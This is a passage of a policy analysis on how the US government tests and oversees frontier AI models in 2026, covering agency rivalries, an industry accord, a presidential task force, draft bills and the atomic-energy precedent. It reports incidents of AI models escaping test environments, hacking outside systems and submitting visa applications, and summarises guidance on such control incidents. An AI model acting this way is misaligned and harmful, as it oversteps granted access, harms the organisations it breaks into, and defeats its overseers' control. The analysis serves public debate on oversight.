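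CISA had the opposite problem: it had a leading role formally, but fewer and fewer resources to carry it out. By June the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, as Michelle Nie of CNAS noted. Trump's fiscal 2027 budget proposed cutting its funding by another $707 million, about 47 times the NIST center's annual funding. In April the NSA and the NIST center had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

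Trump nevertheless gave CISA 30 days to issue new security directives for civilian agencies and expand the defensive tools available to them. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, including covered models where appropriate. Chilukuri warned that many of these organizations had barely caught up with the security practices of a decade earlier. A hospital with nobody to repair security flaws would get limited use from a model that finds hundreds of them.

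The third lead department, the Treasury, had to form the clearinghouse for software flaws but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The NSA had the hacking expertise and the final word on which models were covered, while CISA was losing staff and the Treasury was new to the work. The order could look balanced because two of the three lead departments were civilian, but civilian agencies that lack the capacity for their assigned roles are unlikely to check a strong intelligence agency.

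### A finished framework that nobody published

The White House said it had completed the framework by the August deadline but did not release the text. An official told Axios only that discussions with industry about "next steps" were under way. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met administration officials, but neither side announced an agreement. The White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

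The largest developers knew much more than the public. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had read a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests without government interference during development. In these tests, a company tries different versions of a model on users. The White House agreed. The request may well have been sensible, but smaller competitors and independent researchers had no chance to comment on it.

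The administration also excluded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) connects the exclusion with Cairncross's hope that American open models would become a leading choice worldwide. Reviews could slow their release, and Chinese developers would have had little reason to volunteer anyway. But an open model is harder to control after release. The NIST center warned in its GLM-5.2 assessment that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong. An American open model with the skills of Mythos would fall outside the program, although it would arguably need a review before release more than a closed model would.

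Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an industry event in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access. He did not name the companies in the discussions or confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government network or receiving a model for testing.

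The NSA had uses for the models beyond testing them. The New York Times reported that month that the agency was experimenting with Mythos, both to check the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba said people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. That assurance covers the NSA's use of a model, but not what the agency would recommend if a model it wanted for its operations turned out to be too dangerous for the public, or if a safeguard that protected the public interfered with the agency's work.

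In October, Conner's open questions still included who had access to the framework and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could keep Britain's institute from testing American models before release. In November, the administration refused to release the framework's text.

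## Intelligence leadership and proposed laws, autumn 2026

Between September 29 and October 4, 2026, President Trump gave AI a new official name, got six companies to sign a promise to police themselves, and put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new task force. An intelligence official now led AI policy, but testing stayed partly under civilian control. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews of new models in early October and had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

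### The new name

Trump signed the renaming order on September 29. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives its number as 14434. According to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws keep the old term.

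The order renamed the offices in this dispute but did not change their powers. The NIST center became CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.

Trump called on Congress to adopt the name "superintelligence", and his science adviser's proposed legal definition was due at the end of November. Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. A law that also applied it to customer service chatbots would need a careful definition to avoid regulating far too much or too little.

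### What the companies promised

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. The text is about a page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

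1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
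4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the NIST center test its models, did not sign.

The clause about hacking responded to real events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that on the day of the signing the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer might help in such a case, because the people who run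 the controls could reach the board without going through those executives.

The design closely resembles how listed companies control their financial reporting, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and a board audit committee. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office and helps lead the new task force, relies on this resemblance. He and other officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to boards have such serious consequences under securities law that they rival traditional government oversight.

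That claim is too strong. Financial auditors follow detailed standards, and a public board inspects their work. The accord has no agreed standards yet and nobody to inspect the auditors. Securities law mainly protects investors from being misled, and a company can tell its investors the truth about a danger without reducing it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning protects the company if an investor sues, but it doesn't protect a hospital whose network a model breaks into.

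Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord creates no legal duty, though it allows that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

A promise of this kind can still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has long brought cases against companies that break their published privacy promises. It might do the same to a company that advertised its compliance with the accord but skipped the audits. A company that never signed, or that openly withdrew, would not face this risk.

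### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members. The table, based mainly on Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), shows how the Force divided its work at its first official meeting on October 15.

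| Person | Usual office | Job in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the Force; leads the working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense and the Pentagon's technology chief | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
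| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Presidential adviser | Leads a study of AI risks |

None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which had the government's longest-standing testing agreements with the companies.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from the October 15 meeting, which makes the report due around February 12, 2027. The risk study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Under its charter, the Force also aims to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

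#### Powers and legal basis

The Force rests on the president's authority over his officials and on a charter it adopted at the October meeting, not on an act of Congress. A president can tell his officials to work together, but a charter cannot give them powers over private companies that the law does not already provide. The Force can therefore study, coordinate and recommend. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. His own office has no authority to regulate companies, since Congress created it in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies.

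The leaders nevertheless wrote to AI companies in the tone of a regulator, saying they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The first case before them involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Yet participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. The letter did not make clear how soon companies had to report or which incidents counted.

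The White House gave Michael the job of developing "protocols and mechanisms" for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Anthropic would have to report its failures to the official who had defended its blacklisting by the Pentagon. Other companies that sell to the Pentagon have a milder version of the same problem, because an engineer deciding whether to report a minor incident may well consider how it could affect the next contract.

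One argument for Michael's role is that a model that breaks into outside systems may reach military networks, and the Pentagon would need to know quickly. But a civilian office could meet that need by receiving every report and forwarding the urgent ones to the Pentagon.

#### Who wants oversight

The Force's leaders disagree about regulation. Curi places Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles among those who have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes. Sacks and Michael are wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael has the closest ties to the armed forces and is among the most skeptical of regulation, so the Force does not divide neatly into civilians who want light rules and security officials who want strict ones.

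Under Michael, a military takeover is a less likely danger than the Pentagon collecting information about failures without pressing the companies to change much. Kupor told Curi that static legislation could quickly become obsolete and suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

### The person and the office

Clayton is a civilian. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. His Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post took place only in July 2026. His years supervising a system of controls, audits and disclosure suit him well to the accord.

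Trump may have chosen the man and cared little about the office. Kupor's appointment supports this reading. Running the government's personnel system does not prepare someone to lead work on power grids and banks, but Kupor had a long career in Silicon Valley. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes Clayton describing the Force's purpose as keeping America ahead in superintelligence and putting the American people's interests first, which does not sound like a description of espionage. In a body that lasts 120 days, the chairman's habits and contacts may matter more than which agency he leads.

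Over a longer period the office probably matters more than the person who holds it. Most of its staff work with classified material, and Clayton's successor may have spent a whole career in intelligence. The office also determines how outsiders see the arrangement, and the Commerce Department objected on those grounds in May to an evaluation center inside the same office. Clayton's years as a securities regulator might reassure an American company, but they would do much less to reassure a foreign government that worries about American spying.

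Early evidence suggests that Clayton's intelligence post is shaping the Force more than his earlier career in securities regulation. Securities regulation depends on public disclosure, so a Force that followed it would make companies publish serious incidents and would set public standards for their auditors. An intelligence agency collects reports for the government's own use. Under the only reporting system the Force has announced, companies report to the government, and the Force has not said whether the reports will be published. However, Michael, not Clayton, is designing that system.

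### What the NIST center does now

The NIST center continued its work during these changes. Its official mandate is still to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. NIST's news list for the center shows three kinds of work in 2026, none of which required new legal powers.

The center's most visible work is its assessment of Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the summer, then turned to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 14. The center can examine these models without permission because they are open-weight, unlike American companies' closed models.

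The center is also taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to methods, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have a model's help. In a typical study, researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. The NSA's classified benchmark instead measures how well a model itself hacks. A model may know a great deal of biology and still be of little use to an amateur who cannot carry out the laboratory work, or it may be unimpressive on a test and yet help a beginner past the one step where most beginners fail.

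Such studies are slow and need many volunteers, so companies, universities and governments benefit from agreeing on how to run them. Anyone can read and criticize the draft guide, but not the NSA's benchmark. The comment period will close about ten days after the Force's report is due, so the final guide will come too late to shape the report.

Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, the center also helps evaluate AI models for USAi, a platform for federal employees. This brings the civilian center closer to procurement, where the Pentagon's conflict of interest arose. The conflict is weaker here because the buyer and the tester belong to separate agencies, and the center gains nothing if a model passes.

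#### The incident guidance of October 20

On October 20 the center, the NSA, CISA and other agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It gives ten practices to help organizations plan for, recognize, contain and report what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes a significant real-world action that its user did not intend. NSA (2026) gives three examples: an agent bypasses restrictions to reach unauthorized systems, moves sensitive data elsewhere, or finds and exploits a flaw to gain access. The companies had disclosed much the same behavior that summer.

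Neither agency's announcement says which center led the work on the guidance, but the wording suggests that it was NIST's. The NSA's press release lists the NIST center first and says that the NSA's own center "joins" it, and NIST's announcement also puts the NIST center first. The NSA's role was still more than nominal, because it issued the guidance as one of its cybersecurity information sheets and recommended it especially to people who protect military networks and defense contractors.

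This guidance is good evidence that civilian and intelligence testers can work together on public advice. Both understand the technical problem of loss of control during a test, and neither had to give up authority to write the guidance. It is weaker evidence that they can cooperate on harder matters. The agencies "strongly encourage" companies to follow the ten practices, but they did not have to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release or whether the public should see its test results.

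The guidance also overlaps with Michael's work. Five days after the Force gave him the job of designing the government's warning system, the center and its partners advised companies on how to handle and report an incident. Unless the guidance and the warning system are consistent, a company could follow the published advice and still fall short of what the Force expects.

### The refusal to release the framework

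In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models. The five Democratic senators' deadline for an unclassified account had passed in early September. This had not changed by December 5.

The refusal to publish the framework became harder to defend as the government used the reviews more. Officials had by then reviewed models from three of the largest developers, and keeping a framework private can do more harm once it is in use.

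By the end of autumn, the companies had made public promises that nobody could enforce. The government kept the rules for its reviews secret, even though the reviews had real influence over when products reached customers. In February, Clayton's Force could recommend publishing the review procedure, which would take no new law.

### The proposals in Congress

Only Congress can give an agency lasting authority to test models and act on the results, and members of both parties have tried to do so. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, are behind the FRONTIER Act, and the Great American AI Act is another proposal. Two others take very different approaches, with a Senate bill that would make a model's release depend on a government program and a draft from Anthropic that would make the government prove its case to a judge.

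Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold that Biden had used. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would report test results to each developer and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

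On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would override some state laws and that safety advocates called it weaker than the leading bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws because its wording was "not precise enough".

The table compares the two proposals with the arrangements that the administration already uses.

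| | In use, autumn 2026 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | Informal requests; export controls, as in June | Ban on deployment for developers that do not comply | Government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Outside evaluators | Accord promises an outside auditor or evaluator | Energy Department arranges independent assessments where feasible | Evaluators need no license |
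| Courts | Companies can sue after the government acts | General law on challenging agency decisions | Government must persuade a court before it can block a model |
| Status | In force; framework unpublished | Introduced in 2025, not enacted | Under revision after the leak |

#### Who should have to prove what

The proposals differ most over the burden of proof. The Senate bill would bar a developer that stayed out of the program from releasing its model, however safe the model was, while Anthropic's draft would allow a release unless the government convinced a court to block it.

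Anthropic has an interest in its version because it is one of the companies the law would regulate. It would benefit from a high bar for blocking models, a free choice of evaluators and relief from differing state rules. The June export controls also gave it reason to want a court involved. Requiring officials to first present evidence to a judge would have kept the Commerce Department from acting through an unexplained letter, and would make it harder for any president to favor one company over another.

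These are good reasons for a hearing, but they do not justify so demanding a test. Before release, evaluators can usually show what a model can do, but rarely that someone is about to use it to cause a catastrophe. A model that really helped people make biological weapons might pass Anthropic's test simply because the government could not name a plotter or a date. A better rule might let an agency impose a short delay on stated evidence and require it to persuade a court to extend the delay. Judges already examine classified evidence in private when they have to, so secrecy would not make this impossible.

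Licensing evaluators raises a smaller version of the same problem. If evaluators did not need a license, a company could hire a weak or friendly one and truthfully say that it had passed an independent assessment. A licensing agency could make sure that evaluators were competent and independent, but it would also gain power over who could criticize the companies and the government. There are few qualified evaluators, and a slow licensing office could easily leave too few to do the work.

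#### The choice of the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department over the NIST center and the NSA. The department has the computing power and secure laboratories for the work, and its testers would not answer to the official who buys AI for the armed forces. But it also promotes AI in its own laboratories through the Genesis Mission, so it might hesitate to delay the companies whose models it uses.

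Under the bill, the NIST center would still be needed to develop public methods and publish comparisons, which the Energy Department's classified testing would not do by itself.

#### The calendar and the White House

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by December 5. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Force is due to report about six weeks later, so the new Congress will probably receive the administration's recommendations early in its term.

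Those recommendations are unlikely to include a new commission. In September the administration persuaded other G20 members to support the Carolina Principles. The principles call for governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). At the September ceremony, Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

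A bill that established the NIST center in law would fit the Carolina Principles better than one that created a new agency, because the center already exists. The bill could secure the center's budget, protect its director from sudden removal and require it to publish. None of these steps would force a company to submit a model, so they would probably meet less resistance than mandatory testing.

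## How far the 1946 case applies to AI

A law that put the NIST center in charge of testing AI would repeat, on a small scale, what Congress did for atomic energy in 1946. Whether the earlier decision supports the later one depends on how alike the two cases are. As an argument, the analogy has four premises:

1. Frontier AI, like atomic energy, is a powerful technology with both military and civilian uses.
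2. A defense or intelligence body has a head start and will keep control unless someone takes it away.
3. The experts who know the technology best fear the secrecy that such a body would bring.
4. A civilian body can take the lead without weakening the country's defense.

The conclusion is that a civilian body should lead and the armed forces should have a formal voice.

### Testing the premises

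Frontier AI clearly has both civilian and military uses. Civilians already use it widely, whereas in 1946 Congress could only guess how widely they would use atomic energy. But the two kinds of use are harder to separate in AI. Uranium for a bomb needs much more enrichment than uranium for an ordinary power plant, so an inspector can measure whether a factory is enriching it to the level a bomb needs. The same AI model can be used to repair a hospital's software or to break into it. Hatz points out in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent and that it is very hard to verify that an advanced model is safe.

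The choice of overseer matters more for AI than it did for atomic energy. In 1946, Congress could have left the bombs with the army and given the reactors to a civilian agency. Nobody can divide a frontier model that way, so a body that delays a model because of its hacking ability also delays it for programmers, lawyers and schools.

The premise that the military has a head start is the least accurate for AI. The army had one in 1945, but civilian testers started early in AI. By May 2026 the NIST center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also gave it versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers see more of what a model could do. The NSA knew more about hacking, but Trump's June order gave it its leading role. In October, the Director of National Intelligence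 also took charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

Congress took atomic energy away from the army, while Trump moved the lead on AI toward the intelligence agencies. Supporters of civilian oversight of AI therefore have less to dismantle than McMahon did. But they cannot use one of his side's best arguments, that the war was over and the country should return to peacetime government, because the officials who turned to the NSA in 2026 were responding to a new danger.

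Experts are also more divided than the third premise suggests. Many work for companies that keep their models secret for commercial reasons, and some want stricter secrecy because a thief could misuse a stolen model. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects the leading developers to put up little resistance to government control. He describes Anthropic as deeply security-minded and thinks people who believe they are close to superintelligence may be relieved to hand over some responsibility.

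Leicht fears secrecy mainly because it would shut out people who can correct mistakes. After an OpenAI model escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong. Leicht would feel much worse if an intelligence agency had done it. Outside researchers share some of the atomic scientists' fears, but they have not built a comparable alliance over which agency should test models. One reason may be that the atomic scientists could fight a bill at public hearings, whereas the main AI decisions of 2026 came in executive orders and confidential letters.

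As for the fourth premise, no civilian agency could have run atomic energy in early 1946. Congress created one and gave it the army's plants. The NIST center still lacks money and legal powers, so several groups want to build it up. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes making the center the government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger center that would have separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research, and would coordinate with the defense department and the intelligence agencies.

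OpenAI has an interest here because the center would test its models. Still, a weak start need not disqualify a civilian agency. The AEC was also ill-equipped at first, but it grew because Congress gave it money and legal powers. The fourth premise is plausible for a center with similar support but not yet true of the existing one.

### Five differences

The most obvious difference is ownership. In a statement to the Senate, Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, noted that the government kept its monopoly for nearly a decade after the AEC was created. AI companies own their models and can choose how much to show the government. This makes the AEC a poor template for an AI agency, but it strengthens the Commerce Department's argument that companies would share more with a civilian overseer.

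The government can still put pressure on private owners through procurement, research funding, classified deployments, export controls and access to critical infrastructure programs, according to Campus Technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that authority over a model's release now matters more than ownership. In the dispute over Fable 5, companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision, and nobody could say who had the final word. Amazon, whose cloud business runs other companies' models, reportedly raised the alarm. The article suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", a complication that Congress did not face in 1946. Choosing between a civilian agency and the NSA would only partly settle who controls a release.

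The second difference is legal power. The AEC could refuse a license, but the NIST center has only voluntary agreements, so a developer could refuse to cooperate even if the president named the center the lead agency. The NSA has no legal power to stop a release either. Congress therefore has a reason to legislate, whichever agency it prefers.

Models are also easy to copy. Only one agency can hold a particular bomb, which is why the AEC and the armed forces fought over custody for twenty years. Two agencies can test copies of the same model at the same time, so giving the NSA access does not require taking access away from civilians. But a thief needs only one copy, and nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them, which strengthens the case for having intelligence agencies help guard unreleased models.

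Most AI use is commercial, which favors a civilian overseer with published rules. Hardly anyone would have lost a sale over a secret delay to a reactor design in 1947, but a similar delay to a frontier model can disrupt many businesses, which cannot plan around rules they have not seen. The Commerce Department understands these business costs better than the NSA does, though it may also give them too much weight.

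Finally, foreign rivals are much closer than they were in 1946. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, but Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download. This competition is a good reason for security officials to protect American models, especially because a RAND Corporation report found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. It is a weaker reason to let those officials decide on releases, because holding back an American model gains little time if a similar foreign one is about to appear. *The Cairo Review* also warns that unpredictable intervention by Washington makes Chinese open models more attractive.

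### Five proposals and their use of the precedent

#### The law of 1954

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, prefer a later precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear technology to private companies under a single federal regulator. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that a country facing a rival great power needs clear, centralized rules that encourage commercial development. They credit the 1954 framework with helping the United States lead safely and securely in both commercial and military nuclear technology.

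The 1954 law fits AI better than the 1946 law in the most important respect, because it was written on the assumption that private companies would develop the technology. But nuclear companies entered a field the government already controlled, and they needed its permission from the start. AI companies built their industry without permission, so a similar law would take away a freedom they already have. The safety record was also worse than de La Bruyère and Picarsic suggest. The single regulator they admire also promoted nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely for that reason.

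#### The Energy Department

Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the comparison with the Manhattan Project "breaks down rather quickly". He points out that private companies, not the government, have the key people, money and intellectual property. He finds more value in what the project left behind, especially the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and its nearly 80 years of experience in protecting nuclear secrets.

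His best example is the Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing companies develop reactors. It separates the teams of scientists working with each company so that one company's secrets do not reach another. An AI tester could do the same, which would answer developers' fear that showing a model to the government might help a competitor.

Poneman also wants comprehensive legislation soon, on the model of the 1954 Act. He compares the alternative to the internet, whose designers left security for later, at great cost. But he wants the Energy Department to both help develop AI and make it safe, which would recreate the AEC's conflict between promotion and regulation. He also once ran a company that enriches uranium and recommends new reactors to power data centers.

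#### Safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a more extreme possibility, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She takes no position on whether it should. To make such a project safer, she recommends a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress.

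Before the project trained a larger model or gave it new permissions, its staff would have to present evidence that this was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Any technical employee could briefly halt training, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Employees could also take a safety objection to an independent panel, with a representative who kept their identity secret. This last safeguard deals with a problem that civilian control did not solve in 1954, when the AEC used Oppenheimer's advice against him.

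Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Interim Committee of 1945 as a precedent for civilian leadership. That precedent is doubtful because the committee also commissioned the bill that became May–Johnson. She makes a stronger point when she criticizes the committee for keeping scientists as advisers whose recommendations were not binding.

#### Dividing the power

Leicht accepts much of the case for government control. When officials ask whether someone might steal a model or get around its safeguards, companies can offer only probabilities, and he thinks no government will be satisfied with those for long. He expects officials to overreact to each new incident and then only partly reverse what they did, so that control gradually becomes more concentrated.

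Classification speeds this up. Once important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders cannot check. Leicht would therefore divide power in three ways:

- **Within the executive branch**, civilian agencies would keep a real role. He cites the NIST center's recovery from near irrelevance as proof that good testers eventually get invited back.
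- **Between the president and Congress**, legislators would pass a workable law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act. He warns that laws written in a panic, such as the PATRIOT Act after September 11, tend to give the executive more power.
- **Between government and outsiders**, independent evaluators would become so good at testing that the NSA could no longer claim to be the only competent choice.

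He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and a body to investigate AI incidents, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can issue subpoenas but does not regulate.

Leicht's proposal suits a privately owned technology better than a single commission would. Its weakest part is the hope that outside evaluators can prevail by showing greater competence. They cannot show that their tests are better if the NSA keeps its benchmark secret, and they depend on companies or the government for access to unreleased models. Leicht admits that his measures can only slow the concentration of power.

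#### Leadership by a security agency

The best argument for putting the NSA in charge is that hacking is the easiest danger to observe and the agency has classified knowledge of real attacks. Representative Jim Himes called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are", and the agency advertises a "hacker mindset".

Speed strengthens the argument. If a test finds a flaw in military networks or the power grid, the NSA can warn the people who defend them without first arranging clearances. A small civilian office would lose time relaying messages. A bad release is also a worse mistake than a needless delay, since it may be irreversible and the delay only costs money for a few weeks.

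This is a strong case for giving the NSA early access, the classified hacking tests and a guaranteed hearing. It does not show that the NSA should also judge biological dangers or decide what the public learns, and it does not address the NSA's interest in using the same models for spying. Someone who accepts the whole argument about hacking could still prefer a civilian agency to make the final decision, provided that it had to listen to the NSA.

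### A hypothetical model, thirty days before release

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model thirty days before its planned release. The model is very good at hacking and can help amateurs with biology lab work. During testing, it finds an undisclosed flaw in widely used network equipment. The NSA has been secretly exploiting that flaw to spy on a foreign government. Testers also find an easy way around the model's biology safeguards.

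To keep the comparison fair, suppose that Congress has given the lead agency, whichever it is, the power to delay a release for another thirty days if it states its evidence. A longer delay would need a court's approval. No such law exists in 2026.

| Step | Civilian lead | NSA lead | Civilian lead with a liaison committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: access | NIST center receives the model and sets the testing plan | NSA receives the model and sets the testing plan | NIST center sets the plan and must inform the committee at once |
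| Days 2–15: hacking tests | Center runs unclassified tests and asks the NSA for classified ones | NSA runs both | Center runs unclassified tests; NSA has a right to run classified ones |
| Days 2–15: biology tests | Center, with Energy and Homeland Security laboratories | The same civilian agencies, if the NSA asks them | Center, with Energy and Homeland Security laboratories |
| Days 16–22: objections | Developer can dispute the published criteria; NSA can object only informally | Developer can object without seeing the benchmark; civilian agencies can object only informally | Developer can dispute the criteria; committee can appeal to the president through the defense secretary |
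| Days 23–30: decision | Director of the center | Director of the NSA | Director of the center, unless the president overrules the decision |
| What Congress learns | A report with a classified annex | Classified briefings for the intelligence committees | A report with a classified annex, including any appeal |
| What the public learns | Main results and the reason for any delay | Perhaps only that there was a delay | Main results, the reason for any delay and whether there was an appeal |

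The last two rows assume that each body keeps its current practices. Congress could require the NSA to publish more, or allow the center to publish less.

With a civilian lead, the center promptly tells the developer how testers got around the biology safeguards, and it delays the release if the repair takes too long. Its staff also find the flaw in the network equipment and report it to the manufacturer, unaware that the NSA relies on that flaw. The public is safer, but the NSA loses a source of intelligence without having had a chance to argue for keeping it.

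The center is more likely to make a mistake about hacking. NSA testers may know that the model can imitate a real foreign attack but be unable to explain this to staff who lack clearances. If the director is unconvinced, the defense secretary can telephone the president. Congress might never hear about the call, and the developer could not respond to what the secretary said.

If the NSA leads, it understands the hacking danger within days. It then has to decide whether to reveal the flaw it has been exploiting, and whether to release a model that would help others find that flaw. It could delay the release to protect its own operation and tell the developer only that the model had crossed a secret threshold. It might not need a formal delay, since Leicht predicts that officials with early access will learn to "slow-roll the evals", finishing their tests a little later each time.

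The biology problem could easily receive less attention, because the benchmark in the June order measures only hacking. A civilian laboratory might report the weakness on day 15, but it would have no formal way to insist on a delay. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a partial remedy for the order's weaknesses. Under its proposal, the defense department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centers, which private organizations run for the government. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. The assessors could catch technical errors in a secret test, but they would have more trouble detecting a delay that mainly served the NSA's operations.

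**With a civilian lead and a liaison committee,** the NSA hears about the model on day 1 and can tell the center's cleared staff about the flaw. If the center's director still wants to inform the manufacturer, the committee can ask the defense secretary to appeal to the president, who then has to choose between protecting the equipment's users and keeping a source of intelligence. Neither agency decides alone in a dispute where it has a stake, and Congress can examine the record later.

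This design handles the disagreement best, but it needs changes from the 1946 version. Thirty days leave little time for an appeal, so the law would need to set a deadline for appeals. It would also need to define military matters narrowly, because the committee could otherwise object to almost every release. A president could still abuse an appeal to help a favored company.

The officials who understand the biological danger best work mainly in civilian agencies. If only defense officials could appeal, concerns about hacking would get a stronger hearing than concerns about disease, much as military officers had a stronger position than scientific advisers under the 1946 Act. Congress could also give the Energy and Homeland Security departments the right to appeal. A milder option would be to require only a response to their recommendations, following the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities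 Safety Board, an independent agency that Hastings-Woodhouse discusses. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but does not have to accept them.

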